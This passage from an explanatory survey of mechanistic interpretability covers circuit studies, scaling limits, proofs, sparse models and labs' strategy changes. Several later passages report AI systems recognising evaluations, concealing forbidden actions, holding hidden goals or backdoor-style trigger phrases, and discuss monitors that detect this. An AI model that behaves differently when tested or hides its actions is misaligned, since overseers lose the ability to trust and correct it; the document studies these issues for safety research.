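The models and stories also limit the conclusion. Prakash and colleagues tried 15 models and analyzed the only three that scored above 80% both with and without visibility sentences. The swaps gave similar results in all three. None of the larger models they tested could reliably handle visibility in stories with three characters. Without the visibility sentences, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct used the same two lookbacks for three characters as for two.

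They also ran some of the tests on BigToM, an existing dataset with more varied stories. The swaps worked in similar layers, but the pointers occupied different directions in the model's activations. This is preliminary evidence that the lookback is a motif, since the same roles appear in both datasets despite the different directions. A detector built for the pointer in one dataset might well miss it in the other.

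### Symbols in three stages

In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) used a task in which the model has to infer a rule from two examples. After "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", the right continuation of "ks ixe" is "ks", because the examples follow the pattern ABA. Other prompts follow ABB. The tokens are random, so associations between particular words can't help. Llama-3.1 70B got 95% right.

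Yang and colleagues propose that three kinds of attention heads work in sequence:

1. **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and represent the last one by its role, A or B.
2. **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, use the roles in the examples to predict the role of the missing token.
3. **Retrieval heads**, in late layers, find the token that has this role in the unfinished example and copy it.

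Their main test checks whether a head carries a word or the word's role in the pattern. Suppose one prompt has the example "cat dog cat" (ABA) and ends with "sun map", so the answer is "sun". Another has "dog cat cat" (ABB) and ends with "map sun", so the answer is also "sun". (The real prompts had two examples each.) The third word of the example is "cat" in both prompts, but its role is A in the first and B in the second. The researchers copy a head's output at this word from the second prompt into the first. If the head carries only the word, nothing should change. If it carries the role, the model should become more likely to follow ABB and answer "map". As in the lookback study, this predicted answer is wrong for both original prompts.

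The score is how much the patch raises the logit of "map" relative to that of "sun". If the difference rises from −4 to −1, the score is 3, but the model still answers "sun". A positive score therefore doesn't mean the answer changed.

The scores were high at the positions and in the order of layers that the account predicts. Ablating the highest-scoring heads of any one kind quickly reduced the probability of the right answer to almost zero. With random or low-scoring heads, the researchers had to ablate nearly all the heads in the model to get the same effect. The ablations show that the high-scoring heads help cause the right answer, but the researchers didn't compare these heads with those for an unrelated task, so the heads may not be specific to rule induction.

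The evidence for what each kind of head represents is partly correlational. The heads' attention patterns mostly matched the account. A decoder trained to tell ABA from ABB on some tokens was more than 98% accurate on tokens it had not seen. But the outputs of the first two kinds of head also retained some information about the specific tokens, so those outputs are not purely abstract symbols.

### Other models, other tasks and other mechanisms

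In the first version of the paper, Yang and colleagues studied only Llama3-70B and used 20 prompts for patching and another 20 for ablation. The later version covers 13 models from four families. All the Gemma, Qwen and Llama models had significant heads of each kind. The GPT-2 models did badly on the task and showed no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads.

The later version also repeats the patching on analogies between strings of letters and analogies between words. The same three stages appeared, but not always with the same heads. Heads' scores for the ABA task correlated moderately or strongly with their scores for letter strings, while correlations involving word analogies were low or negative. The evidence therefore supports a recurring sequence of stages better than it supports a single circuit shared by all three tasks.

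These results also bear on the debate about in-context learning. Across heads, the score for symbolic induction correlated at only 0.11 with the score for ordinary induction, but at 0.86 with a function-vector score. Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function-vector heads are essentially the same. This is plausible, but both scores measure how changing a head's output at the end of the prompt affects answers to the same task, so we would expect them to correlate.

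Finding the circuit in a model is not enough to predict that the model will answer correctly. Wessel's *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* reports the three stages in three model families, even when prompts contained too few examples for high accuracy. A head's causal contribution grew by up to eight times as the number of examples rose from one to ten. Patching activations between prompts with different numbers of examples raised accuracy on one-example prompts from 17% to 88%.

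Networks can also solve the task in other ways. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on ABA and ABB sequences. These models developed symbol abstraction heads but neither of the two later stages. Instead, they seemed to hold the unfinished example's two tokens in separate subspaces and rotate these, depending on the rule, until the right token was in position for output. The evidence for the rotation comes from plots and decoders, so it is correlational.

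Li and Webb also tested whether a model used roles. They replaced the average activation for role A with the average for role B, or the reverse, and counted how often the model switched to the other rule's answer. A model trained on data in which any token could fill either role switched 98% of the time, while a model trained with each token always in the same role almost never switched. Both models solved new problems of the kind they had trained on with nearly perfect accuracy. Good performance on a reasoning task is therefore poor evidence of a symbolic mechanism, especially if a shortcut would also work.

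More varied training data made models more likely to use roles, but the architecture mattered little. Even MLP-only networks showed the same effect, and they have no attention, so they can't contain symbol abstraction heads. A successful role swap is therefore evidence that a network represents roles, but it doesn't show that the network uses the three-stage circuit.

### Starting from representations

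McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, approached the question from the other end. They asked what form a network's vectors have, without first looking for a circuit. Adding up the word vectors for "cats chase dogs" gives the same result as for "dogs chase cats", so a network needs some way to represent which word goes where. In a tensor product representation, every element (a filler) is combined with its position (a role):

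vector = *W*(*f*₁ ⊗ *r*₁ + *f*₂ ⊗ *r*₂ + …) + *b*

Here *f* ⊗ *r* contains the product of each entry of the filler vector with each entry of the role vector. In the simplest case, the fillers are A = 1, B = 2 and C = 3, and the roles are first = (1, 0) and second = (0, 1). Then "CA" is 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1) = (3, 1), while "AC" is (1, 3). The matrix *W* and the vector *b* stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the structure may not be obvious from the numbers.

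The researchers choose a set of roles, train the equation to match the network's vectors, and then replace the network's vectors with the equation's. They did this in GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, running short programs, and three ways of rewriting sentences. They replaced the input's vectors at every layer, except those for text that was the same in every prompt. With roles designed for each task, accuracy stayed within 2.36 percentage points of the original model's. An equation that treated the input as an unordered set of words did worse on every task, so the method can reject a proposed structure.

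The researchers also edited single parts of the representation. For example, they moved "polite" from the object to the subject in the representation of "The economists stopped the polite tourists", and the model responded as if the economists were polite. Across 31 kinds of edit, the model gave the expected output 90% of the time on average.

These results cover a larger share of behaviour, on more varied tasks, than the three-stage account does, but they explain less about the steps. The researchers' procedure assigns the roles, such as "second letter in the list that is the value of *x*", so the equation starts with the input already parsed. A circuit account would have to explain how the model parses it. McCoy and colleagues compare their work to describing a finished feather without studying how feathers grow.

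A good fit also doesn't mean the network uses every distinction in the equation. An equation that counts from both ends would also fit a network that records only each letter's distance from the start. McCoy and colleagues found similar structure in recurrent networks and MLPs trained on lists of letters, so their results support the idea of separate roles and fillers but don't favour Yang and colleagues' three kinds of head.

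### Wording a conclusion

A well-worded conclusion names the model, the inputs, the share of the behaviour that the account explains, and the interventions that succeeded. Here is an overstated sentence:

*Language models track beliefs using lookbacks.*

This version keeps to the evidence:

*In Llama-3-70B-Instruct, on two-character stories that the model answered correctly, swapping the last token's activations between stories in layers 34–52 consistently redirected the answer to the drink that the lookback account predicts.*

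The second sentence doesn't mention beliefs because this intervention would work equally well if the question were about who poured what. The share of the model's behaviour that the account covers needs its own sentence. The model answered correctly on about 95% of the stories without visibility sentences and 92% of those with them. The account was tested only on correct answers, so it may not explain the mistakes.

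If an ability has more than one definition, the conclusion should also include the measure used. Both "induction heads drive in-context learning" and "induction heads don't matter for in-context learning" are too broad. Yin and Steinhardt's results support a more specific statement, which should include the comparison with random heads: *in models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, ablating induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks about as little as ablating random heads did.*

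Words like "belief", "symbol" and "reasoning" need particular care. One way to check them is to replace them with the operation that the researchers tested. For example, "symbol abstraction head" becomes "a head whose output depends on whether the third item repeats the first or the second". If a conclusion then sounds much less impressive, it had seemed impressive because of the name.

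## Extending circuit accounts to whole models

Every account described so far covers a narrow behaviour, such as naming an indirect object or answering questions about two-character stories. When people ask whether this work "scales" to whole models, they can mean four different things:

1. The methods run on large models.
2. The accounts stay short enough to read as models grow.
3. The accounts together cover most of what a model does.
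4. The accounts support claims about inputs that nobody has tested.

### Running the methods on large models

Researchers have mostly achieved the first of these. Anthropic traced circuits in a commercial model in 2025, and Cammarata writes that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters.

Long outputs are a bigger obstacle than large models. An attribution graph explains one token. If a model reasons for 10,000 tokens before it answers, and each graph has 55 nodes after pruning, the graphs have 550,000 nodes in total. Models also choose tokens partly at random, so a different choice at token 200 changes the text that later graphs have to explain. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team lists sampling, long conversations and tool use among its reasons for thinking that near-complete reverse-engineering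 is still far out of reach (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025).

### Keeping the accounts short

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues hoped to find simple patterns in tiny transformers that would also apply to large ones, and induction heads partly fulfilled that hope. But a recurring pattern shortens the account of a whole model only if it replaces many separate descriptions, and larger models need more neurons for each token.

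Olah hopes that features fall into families. Suppose a model has a feature for each of 20,000 words in each of 50 languages. Listing these million features individually would take a million entries, but a list of words, a list of languages and one rule for combining them would take only about 20,050. How much shorter the description is in practice depends on how many features break the rule. Exceptions add 10,000 entries if 1% of the features break it, and 100,000, which is most of the description, if 10% do.

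Researchers also have to find the families of related features. In vision networks with separate branches, related neurons tend to gather in the same branch. Olah points to a small experiment in which neurons in a network without branches showed the same organisation, which researchers could detect from the weights alone. If related features generally have stronger connections to each other, the weights of a language model might reveal a similar organisation. Superposition would obscure it, because when features have to share neurons, a network does best to combine features that are largely unrelated.

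Olah also speculates about a theory that connects circuits to a model's overall performance. The main example so far is induction heads, whose formation causes a visible bump in a language model's loss during training. Perhaps every circuit lowers the loss by some amount, and complex circuits can form only after simpler ones. Someone who knew these dependencies could explain both how models learn and why larger models do better.

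If the accounts can't be short, AI systems could read the long ones. Olah compared this to the four colour theorem, which computers proved in a way no human can follow. He preferred to keep the work within human reach if possible, partly because auditing one AI system with another raises the question of whether to trust the auditor. But he accepted that automation might be necessary. Methods such as ADAG already leave the labelling to language models.

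### What the accounts leave out

A short account can still cover only a small part of the model. In *Circuits Updates*, Olah (2024) describes a sparse autoencoder with 13 million features, including features for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods. The model, Claude, also contained information about small coffee shops and street intersections in the city. Olah estimates that there are at least a hundred such places per neighbourhood, which suggests at least a hundred times as many features, or over a billion. He calls these rare features a kind of "dark matter". They could be the vast majority of all features, and it may be impossible to extract those below a certain frequency unless the methods become much more efficient.

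The estimate assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature. A model could instead represent a shop as a combination of common features, such as a street, a type of business and a name. The missing part would then be the combinations, which no list of features would contain, however long.

Standard scores make coverage look better than it is. Bushnaq points out that a rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's loss are the hardest to achieve. Papers that report loss on a linear scale hide this difference. A dictionary that captured only half, or even a tenth, of a model's features might raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit. An account that preserves 95% of a model's performance may therefore explain much less than 95% of its mechanisms.

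The most common objection to partial accounts is that the unexplained 5% could contain whatever matters most. Suppose a model reveals passwords when a prompt contains a certain phrase, which appears in one prompt in a million. Even if leaving out the mechanism responsible raised the loss by 10 on each of those prompts, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001, so no score averaged over ordinary text would show the omission.

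Dangerous behaviour may rely on mechanisms that a model uses often. A model that planned to deceive someone would probably use its general abilities to plan and to predict what people believe, so a good account of those abilities might expose the plan. It might miss a memorised response to a secret phrase, which needs neither ability. Researchers can also measure how much of the model's computation is unexplained on the prompts they care about instead of on average text, but they have to know which prompts to examine. For example, error nodes in an attribution graph can show that the features have missed something on a particular prompt.

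The objection is therefore most serious for claims that a model will *never* do something. Olah wants interpretability to support such claims, for example that a model will never lie. He suggests that researchers with a complete set of features could enumerate them, and so cover all of a model's behaviour without trying every input. He calls the idea vague and highly speculative, and his later argument about dark matter makes it harder to believe that the set could be complete.

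Even a feature that researchers have found may not fire every time its concept appears. In the same 2024 update, Turner, Jermyn and Batson note that it is easier to check whether the concept is present when a feature fires than whether the feature fires when the concept is present. To measure how often features fire when their concept is present, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet search 160,000 snippets of text for several concepts. They found that the features didn't perfectly match the concepts researchers had associated with them, and that several features together seemed to represent a broad topic. Someone who monitored only one of these features would miss some cases.

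### How errors add up along a chain

If a chain has ten steps that each hold on 95% of prompts, and their failures are independent, the whole chain holds on about 60% of prompts. Failures usually aren't independent, though, and the true figure can be anywhere from 50% to 95%. It is 95% if all ten steps fail on the same prompts, perhaps because those prompts are in a language the analyst never examined. If no two steps fail on the same prompt, the failures cover 10 × 5% = 50% of prompts, and the chain holds on the rest. The analyst can't distinguish these cases from the steps' separate scores, and so has to test all ten steps on the same prompts.

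Errors in activations also have sizes and directions. Suppose an analyst replaces ten layers with interpretable substitutes, and each substitute adds an error 5% as large as the true activation. The total depends on how the errors combine:

| How the errors combine | Total error after ten layers |
|---|---|
| Each error cancels the previous one | 0% |
| The errors have unrelated directions | 5% × √10 ≈ 16% |
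| The errors all have the same direction | 50% |
| As above, and each layer enlarges the existing error by 20% | 130% |

The first case is deceptive because a later step happens to correct an earlier error, so the final answer is right although two parts of the account are wrong. In the last case, the error becomes larger than the signal. Real substitutes can do something similar, because an early error may give a later substitute inputs unlike its training data, which makes its own error larger. In Anthropic's circuit tracing, the replacement model's response to a small change drifted further from the original model's as it passed through more layers, so the errors there evidently did not just cancel.

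Backup heads are a form of self-repair, which Nanda and colleagues list as an obstacle because it prevents causal interventions from giving clean information.

### One prompt or every prompt

An attribution graph also describes only the prompt it came from. To say something about all prompts, an analyst needs connections that don't depend on the input. Part of every edge meets this condition. For two features at the same position, the edge is the first feature's activation times a fixed weight:

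weight from *s* to *t* = direction that *s* writes · direction that *t* reads

The weights stay fixed from prompt to prompt, and only the activations change. A table of the weights would therefore describe the connections on every input, except for connections that pass through attention, which also depend on the attention pattern.

The difficulty is interference. Suppose a million earlier features write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, in directions unrelated to the one feature *t* reads. If all the directions have length 1, the weight between two unrelated features is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, instead of zero. By chance, nearly 700 of the million weights will be larger than 0.05. If *t* also has ten real connections with weights of 0.05, nobody can identify them by size.

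The graph for a single prompt avoids most of this problem. If only a hundred of the million features are active, the expected number of accidental weights above 0.05 is less than 0.1. This is one reason prompt-specific graphs look much cleaner than the model's weights.

Ameisen and colleagues, who developed Anthropic's circuit tracing, proposed a compromise that takes into account how often two features are active together:

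adjusted weight = weight × average of (*aₛ* × *aₜ*) / average of *aₜ*

Here *aₛ* and *aₜ* are the two features' activations. If a Texas feature and a feature for French verbs have an accidental weight of 0.08 between them but never fire together, the adjusted weight is zero. The weight of a real connection rises from 0.05 to 0.10 if the first factor averages 2.

The averages are computed over a particular collection of text, so the adjusted weights no longer describe the model on every input. If both features fire on an unusual prompt, the accidental weight has its full effect on the model, and an account that discarded it will be wrong there. Interference also complicates counting motifs, because a count in the raw weights would include many accidental wiring patterns and a count in the adjusted weights depends on the text used for the averages.

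### Proving a claim about every input

If a model has few possible inputs, researchers can test them all. A model that finds the largest of four whole numbers from 1 to 64 has 64⁴ possible inputs, or about 16.8 million, which a computer can check. With 20 numbers instead of four, there are far too many inputs to check.

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by using an understanding of the mechanism. It studies small transformers with one attention layer that find the largest number in a list. Such a model can attend mostly to the largest number and copy it to the output. A proof can therefore check pairs of numbers, of which there are only 64² (4,096) ordered pairs, to confirm that the larger number gets enough extra attention. It can then check that copying a number raises that number's logit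 by enough. A computer uses such checks to derive a lower bound on the model's accuracy over all inputs.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and tested them on 151 trained models. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism, and a more faithful understanding gave tighter bounds. This makes the quality of an explanation measurable. A researcher who has misunderstood the model can still write a valid proof, but it will be long or its bound will be loose.

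Unexplained parts weaken the guarantee. Suppose the mechanism puts the right answer 5 logits ahead of its rivals, and six other small effects could each reduce this lead by up to 1. If we don't know how the six are related, the proof has to allow for a total reduction of 6, so it can't guarantee that the model is right. If the effects are in fact independent, they will usually add up to less than about 2.4, and the model will nearly always be right. Gross and colleagues identified the way such structureless errors compound as a key challenge for the approach. This is a strict version of the unexplained-remainder objection, since the proof must allow for everything the unexplained part could do.

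In *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) later extended the method to other small networks trained on group composition, the task Chughtai, Chan and Nanda had used to test universality. For one group, their explanation gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful bound from earlier explanations of the same kind of network, so the proofs exposed gaps that the earlier tests had missed.

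*Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studied MLPs, whose nonlinear functions are hard to summarise without checking many inputs. In one type of model that adds numbers on a clock face, each neuron computes the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, and the neurons together approximate the whole area. This allowed Yip and colleagues to bound the error with the mathematics of numerical integration.

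### Understanding a model with 32 parameters

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) ask for an estimate instead of a guarantee. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) treats an explanation of a trained model as a mechanistic estimate of its performance, meaning one worked out from the model's structure instead of from a sample of its answers. For a model that chooses among ten numbers, "10% accuracy" is a very crude mechanistic estimate. Unlike a proof, an estimate can be made without assuming that all the unexplained parts behave as badly as possible.

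Hilton judges estimates in two ways. The first is to compare their error with that of ordinary testing at the same computing cost. For a model that is right 95% of the time, a random sample of 1,000 inputs gives an estimate with a typical error of

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000) ≈ 0.7 percentage points

A mechanistic estimate has to do at least as well as random testing with the same amount of computation. Random testing is hard to beat for estimating average accuracy, but it is almost useless for estimating the rate of a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs, because a sample of 1,000 will almost certainly contain none. Hilton sees estimating such low probabilities as an application for mechanistic estimates.

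The second way is surprise accounting, which measures how much the explanation leaves to coincidence. Suppose a network answers 20 yes-or-no questions correctly. Random guessing would do this once in 2²⁰ tries, so without an explanation the result carries 20 bits of surprise. If an analyst shows that all 20 answers follow from three weights having the right signs, and each sign was equally likely to be right or wrong, only 3 bits remain. Hilton counts a model as fully understood when the remaining surprise is no greater than the amount of selection that went into training it.

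ARC released a collection of models with between 8 and 1,408 parameters to test these ideas. The largest that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters. They put substantial effort into one with 432 and failed. It is a recurrent network, which reads ten numbers one after another and reports the position of the second largest. With *d* = 16 neurons and *n* = 10 numbers, its size is

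*d* + *d*² + *nd* = 16 + 256 + 160 = 432

Hilton would regard just matching random testing as a major breakthrough for most of the larger models in the collection, including this one.

Llama-3.1-8B is about 250 million times larger than the 32-parameter model. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Hilton's standard is far stricter than the usual one in circuit studies, and difficulty may not grow steadily with size. Cammarata found coarser neurons in smaller vision models, and a tiny network may have no room for a tidy solution. Still, Hilton makes a good case that the field has worked too little on fully understanding slightly complicated models, and that people will probably need to find models with a few hundred parameters easy to understand before they can fully understand models with billions.

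### Training models to have simpler circuits

Researchers can train a model to be easier to explain. For *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) forced most of a model's weights to be exactly zero during training. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero, so each neuron had only a few connections. They trained the models on Python code, then removed as many units as possible while keeping the model's performance on each of a set of simple tasks. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than circuits from ordinary models with a similar loss.

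One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. At the opening mark, one MLP neuron signals that there is a quotation mark, and another signals whether it is single or double. An attention head later uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second signal to the end of the string. The circuit is small enough for a person to follow every connection.

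Another circuit determines whether the model closes one bracket or two at the end of a nested list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over the preceding text, so a longer list should dilute the average. If two opening brackets each contribute 1, the average is 0.2 over ten tokens but only 0.02 over a hundred, and a threshold that works for the short list can fail for the long one. Gao and colleagues predicted this dilution and used it to fool the model. An account that predicts new failures like this is more useful than one that only reproduces the model's known answers.

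Gao and colleagues estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Larger sparse models gave a better trade-off between ability and simplicity, but the researchers had difficulty keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Their circuit accounts covered selected tasks, not the whole model.

A more promising way to understand the models people use is to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned maps that translate between their activations. Gao and colleagues reported early results with this method. People could keep using the ordinary model and study the sparse one to understand it. But this again raises the question of fidelity, because the sparse model might produce the same outputs in a different way.

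### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Sparse autoencoders divide a model's activations into features but don show how the weights use them. Parameter decomposition instead divides the weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) looks for components that add up to the original weights, keeping each component as simple as possible and using as few as possible on any one input. The components are candidates for the model's separate mechanisms.

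In this first version, each component was as large as the whole network, so a thousand components required a thousand times the memory. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, used much smaller pieces. They write each weight matrix as

*W* = *u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

where each piece reads one direction (*v*) and writes one direction (*u*). For a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, a thousand such pieces need 2 million numbers, compared with a billion for a thousand full copies of the matrix.

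A small additional network estimates how much each piece matters on a given input, as a number *g* between 0 and 1. Training then multiplies the piece by a random number between *g* and 1 and checks that the model's output hardly changes. A piece stays intact if *g* is 1, and may be anywhere between fully present and completely absent if *g* is 0. An estimate of 0 therefore passes only if removing any amount of the piece, alone or in combination with other pieces, hardly changes the output. This test is more demanding than ablating one unit at a time, which can more easily miss a mechanism when a backup compensates for its removal.

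The pieces add up to the original weights almost exactly, so the method doesn't leave out part of the model the way a sparse autoencoder misses features. But part of the model can still go unexplained, because some pieces can matter on many inputs without anyone being able to interpret them. Both papers tested the method on toy models whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. The second version recovered those mechanisms more reliably and handled slightly larger models, but these were still much smaller than the language models people use.

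### Why two laboratories changed their strategies

While this work continued, two of the largest interpretability teams moved away from seeking complete explanations. Nanda and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that they were disappointed by progress on ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda, said that in Nanda's view the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead.

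The DeepMind team now starts from a problem in AI safety, finds a task that measures progress on it, and tries the simplest methods first. In one of their examples, Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found that the rate had dropped to 0%, partly because the model often recognised the tests. Researchers made a vector for this recognition from a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it from the model's activations, and the rate rose to about 8%. The experiment did not require a circuit, and features from sparse autoencoders worked no better than the simple vector.

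The same team had spent much of 2024 improving sparse autoencoders, mainly by reducing their reconstruction error. They concluded that this taught them little, because nobody could say what a smaller but still considerable error meant. They learned more from testing practical predictions. For example, they had expected classifiers built from a few interpretable features to work better on unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. They still consider the features useful for discovering things nobody thought to look for.

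This change of direction leaves open whether circuits can add up to an account of a whole model. Nanda and colleagues say they can't rule out that the ambitious goals could be achieved with more time, and call reverse-engineering "one bet among several". Part of their case rests on technical problems, such as self-repair and persistent approximation error. The rest is a judgement about how researchers can do the most good within about ten years, which someone could reject while accepting that the technical problems are real.

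One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have said in advance how their theories would be useful, and that asking for results within ten years steers people away from important discoveries. Another answered that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a critique, argues that judging every method by its practical results selects for methods that beat simple baselines, whether or not they help anyone understand the model.

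The DeepMind team's own proposals partly address that last concern, because a practical task can test understanding. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers who didn't know the goal tried to find it. A similar exercise could compare circuit accounts with simpler methods.

Anthropic announced its own change a year later. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to descriptions of models at other levels of abstraction.

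Lindsey gives mostly practical reasons. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people can learn less from reading what it writes. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators need to know what the models were "thinking". These reasons make interpretability more urgent, but they favour methods that can explain one incident quickly over methods that might explain everything later.

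### Describing models at another level

One of these methods has a language model describe activations in words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of the model they want to study. The first turns an activation vector into a short text, and the second tries to rebuild the vector from the text alone. The researchers reward the pair for accurate reconstruction. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the texts revealed cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and the researchers confirmed these findings with other methods. AI agents equipped with the method also did better than the alternatives at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

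The method is easy to use on a large model, and its output is short by design. The output describes what an activation contains, but not how the model computed it or what later layers do with it. The training also doesn't directly reward truthful descriptions, so a description could include a false statement that helps with reconstruction or doesn't affect it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation led to the description, and that the describing model may invent thoughts. Lindsey says that tools of this kind are becoming the basis of the monitors Anthropic runs, but that they aren't reliable enough to be the main defence.

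The other example is Anthropic's study of a "global workspace", a term from a theory of the human mind in which many specialised processes share information through one small, central store. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Claude has a small set of representations that it can report on, control and use in reasoning, alongside a much larger volume of automatic processing. Anthropic describes the workspace as holding thoughts that don't appear in the model's output.

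The study introduced the J-lens, which Shone and Dunlap later used to interpret neurons. Ayonrinde and Lindsey describe an improved version that sorts a layer's activations into clusters and fits a separate linear map to each. It then combines the maps using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. In their tests, this lens more reliably found the intermediate values a model uses in its reasoning. On the Dallas question, for example, a good lens should show "Texas" in the middle layers without circuit tracing.

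If most deliberate reasoning passes through a small workspace, a short account of that reasoning might be possible even though a complete account of the model is not. The workspace would be larger-scale structure of the kind Olah hoped for, though researchers found it without assembling it from circuits. But the study describes automatic processing, which is by far the larger part, as happening outside the workspace, so an account limited to the workspace could miss a memorised trigger completely. Such an account also needs lower-level evidence, because a concept can be readable from an activation without affecting the answer. Circuits and interventions remain the obvious way to check whether the "Texas" in the workspace is the one the model uses.

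### What counts as one circuit

Researchers who want to explain a whole model in terms of circuits also have to decide where one circuit ends and the next begins. A circuit is usually defined as a subgraph responsible for a given behaviour, so its boundaries depend on which behaviours researchers choose. Because many component circuits are not specific to their tasks, a list of such circuits would describe the same parts repeatedly and still have gaps.

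*Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, 2026) looks to the training process for a definition of a circuit. It starts from the idea that circuits compete during training, much as organisms do in evolution, and that gradient descent keeps those that reduce the loss. The predictions from this idea vary widely depending on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment, and the obvious choices don't seem consistent. The essay concludes that these apparent details are the real problem, and that the field needs a clearer account of what the parts of a neural network's computation are.

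The essay's partial answer is to look for parts that training keeps or discards as a group. In the bracket example, the head that marks closed brackets and the head that reads the mark would belong to one circuit if neither is useful without the other. An MLP block that also helps with capital cities would not belong to it, because training would keep that block anyway. Researchers could test this on copies of a model saved at different stages of training, by checking whether the two heads develop at the same time and whether removing one early on stops the other from forming. This definition, which the essay presents as incomplete, may not give sharp boundaries in a network where most parts have several uses.
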